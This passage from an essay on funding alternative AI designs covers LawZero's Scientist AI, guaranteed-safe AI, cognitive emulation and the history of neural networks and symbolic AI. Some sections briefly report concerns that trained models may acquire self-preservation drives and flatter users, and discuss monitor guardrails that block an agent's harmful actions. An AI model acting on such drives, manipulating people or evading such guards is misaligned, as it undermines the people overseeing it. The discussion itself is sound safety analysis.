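The company does better with the cautious system only if it bears more than about 44% of the harm. A court could make the company pay for the damage to its neighbours. The law could also make the developer pay, and the developer of the fast system would then have to add the expected losses to the system's price. Either way, the losses must fall on someone who can choose a different system.

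Liability is a limited deterrent because a company can't lose more than it owns. If this one is worth $150 million, it will value the fast system at $8.5 million a year and the cautious one at $7.85 million, even if the law holds it responsible for all the damage. Compulsory insurance would fix that if insurers could tell the two systems apart. But a hundred plants have a 37% chance of a year without an accident using the fast system and a 90% chance using the cautious one, so a clean year proves little. With 500 plants, the chances are 0.7% and 61%, so a clean year is much more informative. But AI developers replace their models so often that by the time insurers had enough data, it might be about a system nobody sells any more. No company or insurer could pay for an accident that ruined a whole country, so only a rule that stops people from using the system beforehand would help.

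A safer design that stops improving can also lose buyers for good reasons. In the example, if further development raised the fast system's savings to $15 million without making it more dangerous, it would be the better choice even for a buyer who bore every loss. That buyer would net $10 million from the fast system and $7.5 million from the cautious one.

Regulators can take the decision away from the buyer. An airline can't fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, however cheap it is, and a government department can refuse to buy software without evidence of its safety. Delaney and colleagues think governments may eventually require advanced AI to be safe by design if the research produces promising results. They doubt that regulation could require the research itself, since nobody knows whether it will work. Lawmakers may therefore have to wait for a working design, but without a law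 to protect it, the design may not attract enough money to be made to work. A law passed before the technology is ready may fail, as California's 1990 rule on electric cars did.

### Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build an AI system with no goals of its own. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), it started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. The plan came from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. The design still uses neural networks, large amounts of data and powerful computers, but it rejects training a system to pursue goals.

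Bengio thinks current training methods teach models unwanted goals in two ways. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Rewarding it for answers that people like then gives it an incentive to influence people, for example by flattering them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that would work in four steps:

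- Labelling: a program rewrites ordinary text as a record of who said what. "This pill cures baldness" becomes "this website said on this date that the pill cures baldness". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts.
- Prediction: a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the evidence.
- Explanation: for harder questions, another network suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges how likely each one is.
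- Release: ordinary program code asks the Predictor how much giving the answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

Suppose ten websites publish articles praising the pill. A language model learns that text about the pill tends to continue with praise. The Predictor considers possible explanations for the praise, including that the pill works. Say it starts with a 10% chance that the pill works, a 50% chance that ten such articles would appear if it does, and a 20% chance that they would appear if it doesn't, because the seller might have paid for them. By Bayes' rule, the articles raise the chance that the pill works to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.18), or about 22%, so the Predictor treats them as evidence without assuming they are true.

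The training also follows a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, which means that it never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a panic that makes the bank fail. A system rewarded when its forecasts came true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, so the results of its forecasts can't affect that training run, though it can still predict what a forecast would cause.

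### What the safety proof depends on

A network might turn out dangerous by accident, even if nothing in its training encourages it. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely this is:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Untrained networks, whose weights are random, can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

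The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are in fact small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because a serious harm would require many separate misjudgments that fit together. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of networks made each of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

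Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But the figure is tiny because it does assume independence. A neural network treats similar cases alike, so its mistakes are rarely independent. If one network in a thousand failed to recognise that flattery can harm a vulnerable person, that fault could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be one in a thousand. *R* could still be small for other harms, but someone would have to show that it is.

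Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could prove that *R* is too large by finding dangerous networks, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small. The labelling program exists only as a list of requirements, and the theorem doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor or agents built around one.

The rule for releasing answers has a gap too, because it limits the added risk of each answer separately, and many small increases can add up. The rule measures harm in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Going from a 0.1% chance of harm to 0.2% adds about 0.69, while going from 50% to 50.1% adds only 0.004, so the rule is much stricter about rare harms. But with a limit of 0.1 per answer, fifty answers that each added 0.09 would all pass, and together they could raise the chance of harm from 0.1%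 to about 8%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving the whole system a risk budget, but they leave the details for later.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety in this design. That may be true of the Predictor alone, since the same training is meant to make it both accurate and honest. But a customer would compare it with the best agent on the market, which has learned from the results of its actions in ways that LawZero's rule forbids. How much the rule reduces ability will be unclear until LawZero trains a large Predictor and tests it against such agents.

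### A guard instead of a rival

LawZero may not have to win that comparison. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail for other companies' models, and that a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude is only a possibility for later. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high. The displacement argument doesn't apply to such a product, because the companies that make the dominant systems could be its customers.

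A guard can also block harmless actions, though. Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the guard catches nine of the ten but blocks one harmless action in a thousand. It will stop about 1,009 actions, and fewer than 1% of them will be harmful. Somebody has to review the blocked actions or accept the delays, and a company in a hurry may turn down the guard's sensitivity.

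Bengio also says the guard has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero therefore plans to show that its method works on a smaller scale, starting from open-source models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. Keeping the guard as smart as those systems means taking on similar training costs, even if it never competes for the same customers.

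In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. This is a lot for a laboratory without a product, but less than a thousandth of the spending commitments that Anthropic disclosed two months later. The ministers' statements emphasised national control over AI as well as safety, so LawZero's support comes partly from a wish not to depend on foreign companies. Besides developing a better design, Bengio wants companies to stop building ever more capable systems, as he says in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

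### Guaranteed-safe AI

LawZero's theorem is about how likely training is to go wrong, while guaranteed-safe AI aims for a proof about the finished system. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, described the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach needs a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a program that checks a proof that the system meets that definition.

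A heating controller shows how such a proof works. Suppose a room is *d* degrees from its target temperature, and the controller halves this difference every minute. Then *d*² falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so the room can never drift away from the target. This proof covers every starting temperature, while a tester could try only some of them. But it relies on a model of the room in which the difference always halves. The proof no longer applies if somebody opens a window and the heater can't keep up.

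Defining what counts as safe can be just as hard. Engineers can specify a safe range for the temperature of a room or the voltage of a power grid, but nobody knows how to specify everything a general assistant should avoid. Bengio and colleagues, whose guardrail also needs a definition of harm, say that a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

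The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research. The first plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI control something important, such as an energy network, only if there was proof that doing so was safe enough. ARIA (2025) intended to give one organisation an £18 million grant to do all the machine-learning research. ARIA also hoped to persuade the world to use powerful AI only with gatekeepers, which would have given the safer design the protection it lacks according to the displacement argument.

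Both parts of the plan changed. ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple, who was then running the programme, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's new plan, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers in time to matter has become less likely.

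The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where proofs already have a good record. A decade ago, DARPA had attackers try to break into vehicles running software with proven security properties. The proven parts withstood the attacks, even in a helicopter. But the proofs were laborious. The proof for one of these programs, the seL4 operating-system kernel, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years, including work on the proof tools. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Ammann is betting that AI agents can find such proofs quickly. People wouldn't have to trust the agents, because a small, well-tested program can check a proof whoever wrote it. They would still have to read the statement the agents had proved to make sure it was the right one.

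According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme invites teams to build security software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks the results. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. If it succeeds, guaranteed safety will have a niche in software and perhaps in industrial control. But the programme has largely stopped trying to build a different kind of AI. It relies on scaled models to write the proofs, and Dalrymple hopes the leading companies will use its tools to train better models.

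### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London start-up, chose a different kind of limit. It says it spent many months on dead ends before settling on cognitive emulation, which aims for control, meaning a system that does exactly what people tell it to and nothing else. The company believes that giving AI good values of its own is a much harder problem that nobody has solved.

A cognitive emulation would reason in ways that people can follow and would have known limits. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* explains that it would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* says this means dividing work into components, using language models sparingly, and training them for specific, predictable tasks. For example, a program for paying invoices might use a language model only to read the date and the total from a scan. Ordinary code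 would then compare the total with the original order, and a clerk could look at the result of each step.

Cognitive emulation could perform much worse than other approaches, as programs that imitated human reasoning did in chess, where brute-force search won. A company using it would have to reject any method that worked better than human reasoning but people couldn't follow. Long chains of components also accumulate errors. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, the whole job is right only 82% of the time, unless checks between steps catch mistakes.

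Conjecture has turned the idea into Tactics, a product for programming with language models. The company advertises it as reliable and easy to review at every step, and is looking for new partners. It is appealing to the right buyers, since someone who is accountable for each invoice may not care about superhuman ability. But large AI companies can also divide a job into steps and show the results, so Conjecture could lose these customers too, unless its product is more reliable as well as easier to follow.

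### Would a proven safe design find backers?

The leading companies have published little research on designs that are safe from the start. Delaney and colleagues collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted each into one category. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 about understanding how neural networks work internally. Only two were about safety by design, a category that includes guaranteed-safe AI.

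The count leaves out unpublished work and is more than two years old. It includes no papers on controlling AI that may be untrustworthy, yet Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan used those methods as a second line of defence. Companies can change their priorities quickly when a technique works with the systems they already have. Delaney and colleagues see much less reason for companies to turn to safety by design, because it is speculative, and so does little for a company's reputation, and is unlikely to improve its products soon.

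Some people in AI safety think this hardly matters, because a design that was both safe and fully capable would easily attract money and staff. They think the obstacle is the lack of such a design. LawZero's government funding gives their view some support, since it came after a mathematical argument but before a working product.

Others reply that raising money is easier than succeeding. Success would require a new company to reach very capable AI before much richer rivals do, or those rivals to slow down or adopt its method. Both sides could be right, because they define success differently. The money to start a laboratory is available, but a safer design faces the same obstacle as other alternatives if showing that it works requires building it at full scale.

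Many alternatives also have no good claim to be safer. A state-space model is as opaque as a transformer, and a world model that plans its own actions is an agent. Supporters of different designs disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Delaney and colleagues include whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, among the safe-by-design approaches, because a system that thinks like a person might also have human values. Bengio regards human drives in a very capable machine as one of the main dangers. Another approach, agent foundations, tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to design AI on firm principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, moved away from the approach because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

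A start-up with a safer method could try to persuade the leading companies to adopt it instead of competing with them. It would have to show that the method works, that it makes systems measurably safer, and that adopting it would cause only a short delay. It could then license the method or sell itself to one of those companies. Investors may dislike the plan, because an early sale limits their profit. The buyer could also keep the parts that make its models more capable and drop the restrictions that made the design safe.

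## Neural networks and symbolic AI as minority approaches

Neural networks are the basis of every leading AI system, but they were out of fashion for most of the time between the late 1960s and 2012. Symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules, dominated the field for about two decades, then lost most of its funding and prestige.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron, an early neural network. The machine his team built had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Each output unit multiplied its inputs by their weights, added the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the weights to bring the output closer to the right answer. Rosenblatt claimed, correctly, that this rule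 would always find suitable weights if any existed.

In the first demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran notes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that the perceptron couldn't have told squares from triangles of similar size, because it compared pictures only by how much they overlapped. The New York Times nevertheless reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

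Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI who had been at school with Rosenblatt, set out to show what perceptrons couldn't do, and published the results with Seymour Papert in the book *Perceptrons* (1969). For example, a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can't be made to switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose its weights are *a* and *b* and its threshold is *t*. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must both be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the unit switches on when both inputs are 1.

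An extra layer solves this. One unit can detect when at least one input is on, another can detect when both are, and an output unit can switch on when the first is on and the second is off. But Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct output for each unit, and nobody knew how to determine that for the units in the middle.

### How the controversy closed

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in early neural network research and found that much of the field's decline came before Minsky and Papert's book, which is usually blamed for killing the research. The engineer Bernard Widrow's group and another at the Stanford Research Institute had already given up neural networks. Rosenblatt had tried and failed to attract bigger grants well before the book appeared. The Navy's research office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while DARPA (then called ARPA), which backed symbolic AI, could spend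 hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons but died in a boating accident in 1971.

The book's proofs applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. For deeper networks, Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic guess, as Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed out in a 1970 review. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that people came to treat the book as a refutation of the whole approach because symbolic AI had become an established field with its own funding and authority. Papert later gave a similar explanation in a fairy tale, published in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, in which symbolic AI is a jealous sister who wants "Lord DARPA's" money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival.

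Olazaran thinks that a scientific dispute decides which side counts as technically superior, so superiority can't explain who won. This view makes it hard to ask whether the funders' decision was reasonable at the time. In some ways it was, because nobody had a good way to train deeper networks and computers were far too slow. In 2012 AlexNet took five or six days to train on two gaming cards. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same money in 1970 would have bought about a two-millionth of the power, and the training would have taken around 30,000 years. More money in the 1970s might have brought better algorithms and some useful small networks, but it would not have produced AlexNet.

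### A revival and a second decline

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on back-propagation, which made deeper networks practical to train. The algorithm starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would have altered that error, so nobody has to specify what the middle units should do. Paul Werbos had described the idea in a doctoral thesis in 1974, but few people noticed, which probably delayed the field by some years.

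The timing helped too. Olazaran points out that symbolic programs were struggling with speech and images, and that engineers had become interested in computers that, like neural networks, do many things in parallel. The conference now called NeurIPS began in 1987.

The enthusiasm didn't last. Russell and Norvig's textbook, which became the standard after 1995, gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters and emphasized methods based on probability. Zachary Lipton, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, recalls that just before 2012, people who worked with data and images thought one good hand-made feature was worth more than any difference between algorithms. A feature is something a program measures in its data, such as the direction of the edges in part of a picture. Deep networks learn their own features, but they needed more data and computation to do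 this well than most researchers had.

### Jobs, other departments and cheques

Permanent university posts let a few researchers keep working on neural networks while the approach was unfashionable. Graeme Hirst, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, recalls in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* that Hinton was "surprisingly dogged in working against the majority view". Without such posts, the approach might have lost the people who knew how to train deep networks, along with their students, who included two of AlexNet's three authors. But the evidence that tenure made the difference is only moderate. Yann LeCun spent the 1990s in company laboratories and didn't join New York University until 2003. Tenure also protected many professors whose unfashionable ideas never worked.

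There is better evidence that other departments gave neural network research a refuge, because the publications show who was working where. In the 1970s, neural networks had almost no place in computer science, but researchers elsewhere kept studying them as models of the brain or of memory, especially in Europe. A psychologist could publish a network that behaved a little like human memory without showing that it beat a rule-based program. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in both psychology and AI. Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked in Japan throughout the decade, designed a layered network for vision in 1980 that closely resembles LeCun's later ones. If these researchers had needed the approval of AI departments, back-propagation and the design behind AlexNet would probably have arrived later.

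Occasionally a private funder helped. In the 1980s, a caller from System Development Corporation told Hinton that the company was looking for research that would either fail or take many years to succeed. There is no way to tell how much difference the money made. The story comes from a magazine profile quoted in Slashdot's *The Believers*.

Neural networks also had an industrial use. Bell Labs began training them to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR put the technology into its cheque-reading machines. LeCun has estimated that the system was soon reading at least a tenth of all cheques in the United States. The job suited neural networks because there are only ten digits, examples were plentiful, and a machine could pass a doubtful cheque to a clerk.

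Cheque reading showed that neural networks could do a useful job reliably at a time when most experts doubted them, but it didn't pay for much further research. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, split up in 1996, and the team dispersed. Without the cheque readers, researchers would have had less evidence to show sceptics, but Hinton's group in Toronto and others would probably have carried on.

### The Canadian programme

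In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which relies on government money and private donations, started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton proposed it with Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others, and led it for ten years (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, along with Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas in Canada. The programme also included neuroscientists, biologists, physicists and psychologists (CIFAR, *Our Story*).

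Press accounts put the budget at around half a million dollars a year, which was too little to run a laboratory but enough to bring scattered people together regularly. In 2005 the programme held a week-long summer school for 28 students. When NeurIPS turned down a workshop on deep learning in 2007, its supporters held one nearby with CIFAR's help. The funding was also unusually long-term. CIFAR funds each programme for five years and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. This programme still exists under another name, and CIFAR last renewed it in 2025.

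CIFAR often gets credit for saving neural networks, though much of that credit comes from CIFAR itself and from organisations that promote Toronto. The main members already had jobs and other grants. In slides published by the University of Toronto, Hinton credits Canada's science research council as well as CIFAR. Outside CIFAR's programme, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland also trained deep networks on graphics chips, and in 2011 it won a contest to recognise traffic signs. Deep learning would therefore probably have broken through within a few years even without the Canadian programme, though fewer trained people would have been ready to take it up and its supporters would have had less contact with each other.

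CIFAR's earlier support may have mattered more. Its first programme, which began in 1983, helped to bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. The same recruitment effort brought in Raymond Reiter and Hector Levesque, who worked on logic-based AI, then the more popular approach. CIFAR hired good people in both fields and let them continue their work, without having predicted that neural networks would become dominant.

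### Graphics chips and a new conference

Graphics chips are the clearest case of Hooker's hardware lottery and have the strongest evidence, because anyone can time the same network on two kinds of chip. Suppose a graphics chip trains a network 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor of the same price. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, they need about ten years to catch up. On those figures, AlexNet's 2012 result would have come in the early 2020s, when Hinton was in his seventies.

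LeCun, Bengio and other deep-learning researchers started the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2013, after AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition and too late to help the approach survive. ICLR did give them reviewers who accepted the approach, and Bao and colleagues report that it became one of the three most influential machine-learning conferences within a few years. Without it, deep learning would probably still have taken over, though perhaps a little more slowly, since NeurIPS and other conferences were changing too. Earlier workshops did more for the approach's survival because they were held when the main conferences weren't interested.

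### Expert systems and the computers built for them

Symbolic AI lost its leading position soon after its greatest commercial success. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, also called R1, worked out which parts a customer's computer needed. It started with 480 rules, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, and the company said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

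By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, well below the $40 million the systems saved. But a company with a tenth of Digital's sales and equally complicated products would have needed nearly as many rules, and so nearly as many people, to save perhaps $4 million. Companies that had bought expert systems to rely less on scarce experts had to hire another kind of scarce expert to maintain them.

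Many of these systems were written in the programming language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., therefore sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. In the late 1980s cheaper general-purpose computers became good enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) studies both companies along with sellers of expert-system software.

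IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* blames the crash of the expert-systems market on its need for special hardware. That can't be the full explanation, because XCON ran on Digital's ordinary computers, and a company that lost its Lisp machine could have moved its rules to a cheaper one. Maintenance costs explain more of the crash. Still, neural networks had an advantage in hardware. Millions of people who had never heard of AI paid for better graphics chips, while only AI customers paid for better Lisp machines. When those customers left, nobody else had a reason to keep improving the machines.

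The loss of prestige lasted a long time. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. Companies kept using written rules to automate decisions but called the rules "business logic" instead of AI.

### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the most determined attempt to continue symbolic AI on a large scale. Doug Lenat started it in the early 1980s to give computers common sense. Expert systems contained a lot of knowledge, but only about one narrow subject. Lenat wanted people to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias omit as obvious, such as that a person who has died can't buy a house. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years of work, after which the system would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

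Cyc's first funding came from MCC, a consortium that American companies set up to compete with Japan. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* says that Lenat received more than $500 million and 400 researchers, but those figures seem closer to the budget and staff of the whole consortium. In 1994 the project moved to a private company, which still develops and licenses it. IEEE Spectrum reported 24.5 million rules in 2017, and the total has since reached about 30 million.

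Cyc never became able to learn the rest by itself. One reason may be that nobody could make so many rules consistent with one another. A rule that is true in ordinary life may be false in a novel or in another century, so somebody has to specify where each rule applies.

Cyc has lasted longer than most AI companies, so a determined leader and some paying customers can keep an unfashionable approach going. But most of Cyc's knowledge belongs to one company. A student in 1995 could read LeCun's papers, build a similar network and improve it, as thousands later did, but few people outside the company could do the same with Cyc. Private ownership gave the project stability but made it harder to attract the newcomers an approach needs to continue after its founder.

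### Which approach survived better

Around 2000, neural networks were at a low point, which makes that date a fair one to compare with symbolic AI's position now.

| Grade of survival | Neural networks around 2000 | Symbolic AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in the record | Yes | Yes |
| Living research community | Small and spread across several disciplines | Larger, but divided among specialties such as planning and automated proof |
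| Used in a niche | Reading cheques and a few other tasks | Benefits rules, network security, scheduling and checking chip designs |
| Component of the dominant approach | Rarely | Yes, for example search and proof-checking tools |
| Competing at the frontier | No | No |

Symbolic AI looks healthier today than neural networks did when they were a minority approach, so how well an approach survives is a poor guide to whether it will return to the frontier. Neural networks came back because computation and data, which they had lacked, became much cheaper without any effort from their supporters. Symbolic AI lacked people to write and maintain rules, and those people's time became more expensive. That shortage may be easing now that AI systems can write rules and programs, but those systems are neural networks.

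### The approaches that left no champions

Neural networks, like the famous technologies that lost and came back, are not a random sample of minority approaches, because the stubborn outsiders who were right won Nobel Prizes and had biographies written about them. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI research for the US Navy, told Olazaran that researchers had often pleaded for "one more year" and "just one more million dollars". Most of them don't appear in any history of AI, and Rosenblatt might not either if others hadn't revived neural networks after 1971.

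As with the car market of 1900, it is fairer to start from an early list of competitors. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life. Artificial life included robots that react directly to their surroundings and programs that improve by a kind of evolution. In one well-known system, self-copying programs mutated and competed for computer time. Neural networks later became dominant, while symbolic AI kept its niches. Artificial life faded as a field, although its ideas about robots led to a successful vacuum cleaner, and evolutionary programs are still used for some design problems.

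One in three would be a good success rate for neglected ideas, but this sample is far too small and too skewed toward success to generalize from. Clark listed only approaches that were already prominent, which excluded ideas with few supporters and no funding. The list also left out the statistical methods that led machine learning for most of the next 15 years, so an expert choosing which approaches to protect in 1996 could have missed the next dominant approach.

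### Whether the comparison holds at today's prices

Ten years of the Canadian programme cost about $5 million, if the press figure is right. At $300 million, one leading AI system costs as much as about 60 such programmes, before allowing for inflation. Keeping a small research community alive is therefore still cheap, and rising training costs have done little to change that.

The cost of winning has changed much more. AlexNet needed only two gaming cards because its competitors relied on hand-designed features, which extra computation didn't improve. Today's leading systems already use all the computation their developers can afford. A rival method that was ten times as efficient might still need $30 million to match a $300 million system, and it would have to do so before that system improved again.

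But a new method doesn't have to match a leading system at everything at first. In 2009, three years before AlexNet, Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft and within months matched a speech recogniser that a large company had worked on for more than a decade. Speech recognition had a clear test that the students could run on equipment a research group could afford. A minority approach today needs a similar problem, where a small team can show a large advantage and a rich company cares about the answer. If the advantage appears only in a very large general system, support from a patient employer and a summer school won't be enough.

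## Who supports alternatives now

A minority approach needs money and people before it has results, when most experts still expect it to fail. Funding it can make sense even for someone who agrees with those experts, because one more team adds little to an approach that already has many.

### Backing an approach that will probably fail

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Here is a version with invented numbers. Ten teams are working on a problem, and there are two approaches to it. The favored approach has a 70% chance of being sound, meaning that it can solve the problem at all, and the minority approach has a 30% chance. On a sound approach, each team has a 30% chance of finding the solution. If *n* teams choose the favored approach and *m* choose the other, the chances of success are:

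- Favored approach: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7^*n*)
- Minority approach: 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^*m*)

The 0.7 inside the brackets is the chance that a team fails even though its approach is sound.

If all ten teams choose the favored approach, they have a 68.0% chance of solving the problem, and the tenth team adds less than one percentage point. The first team to try the minority approach raises that approach's chance of success from zero to 9%. The best division is seven teams on the favored approach and three on the minority approach, which gives a 71.3% chance that at least one approach succeeds.

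Researchers who only want to be on the side more likely to be right would all join the favored approach. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can lead to a better result. Suppose the teams on a successful approach share the credit equally. When all ten are on the favored approach, each can expect a tenth of its 68.0% chance of success, or 6.8%, while a team that switched would have the other approach's 9% chance to itself. A second team would also gain by switching (7.7% against 7.5%), but a third would lose (6.6% against 8.2%). The teams therefore settle with eight on the favored approach and two on the other, which gives a 71.2% chance of success, almost as high as under the best division.

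These figures assume that the soundness of one approach is unrelated to that of the other. Other assumptions change the value of dividing the teams:

| Relation between the approaches | All ten on the favored approach | Seven and three |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| Exactly one is sound | 68.0% | 83.9% |
| The minority approach is sound only if the favored one is | 68.0% | 65.9% |

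An alternative to scaling is therefore good insurance only if it could succeed where scaling fails. A new kind of network that learns from the same text on the same chips is similar to the last row of the table, because whatever stopped LLMs might well stop it too. A system that learns without human data would be better protection against a shortage of text.

Kitcher's argument also depends on diminishing returns, where each extra team helps less than the one before. Scaling may not work like that, since several small training runs can't replace one large one. Suppose instead that the chances of success are 0.7 × (*n*/10)² for the favored approach and 0.3 × (*m*/10)² for the other. Putting all ten teams on the favored approach would then give a 70% chance of success, and splitting them seven and three would cut it to 36%.

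Either pattern can hold in AI. The scaling law for language models shows diminishing returns, but some useful abilities appear only in large models, and the first company to reach them may win most of the customers. Early research on a new idea is more like Kitcher's case, since a few people with modest computers can learn a lot. This makes a stronger case for giving small sums to many untested ideas than for dividing the largest computers among them.

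### Keeping a disagreement going

In Kitcher's example each team chooses once, but real researchers watch each other's results and change their minds. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulated scientists who chose repeatedly between two methods, as in Cowan's slot-machine problem but with many players who could see some of each other's results. When all the scientists could see all the results, they agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse method, because one run of bad luck could lead everyone to abandon the better one.

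Limited communication and stubborn scientists each helped by keeping both methods in use for longer. Together, though, they could keep a group divided long after the evidence was clear. Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize.

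*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a more recent simulation to test what happens when everyone gets the same advice. Each of 100 simulated researchers had a plan made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of a decision could depend on up to nine others. The researchers improved their plans by changing one decision at a time, within their own expertise, or by copying a more successful neighbour. In some communities they could also consult an AI tool, which recommended that everyone copy ten decisions from whoever was doing best at the time.

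The advice reduced the variety of plans by 25% on average. It also brought quick improvements, but when each researcher could explore 15 of the decisions without help, these often turned into losses because everyone had settled on a plan that was good but not the best. When researchers could explore only five, a small benefit remained.

Fazelpour and colleagues modelled the use of AI tools in science, not competition between ways of building AI. Still, a leaderboard resembles the tool in their simulation, since it shows everyone the current record holder. The simulation also helps distinguish harmless from harmful copying. The tool's advice worked best when the ten copied decisions were largely independent of the other ten. Researchers pursuing a neglected approach could probably copy the leaders' methods of cleaning data without losing much, because clean data is useful to almost any network.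 Copying the leaders' choice of chips would constrain them more, because the chip limits which networks run well.

One objection is that agreement on a single method is what a successful science looks like. Physicists value theories that explain many things at once, and machine-learning researchers have welcomed the transformer for similar reasons. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) reply that physicists have grounds to expect a common theory because all matter consists of the same particles. Nobody has shown that all intelligent systems share a structure. Neural networks began as a simplified model of brain cells, but they became less like the brain as researchers kept whatever worked.

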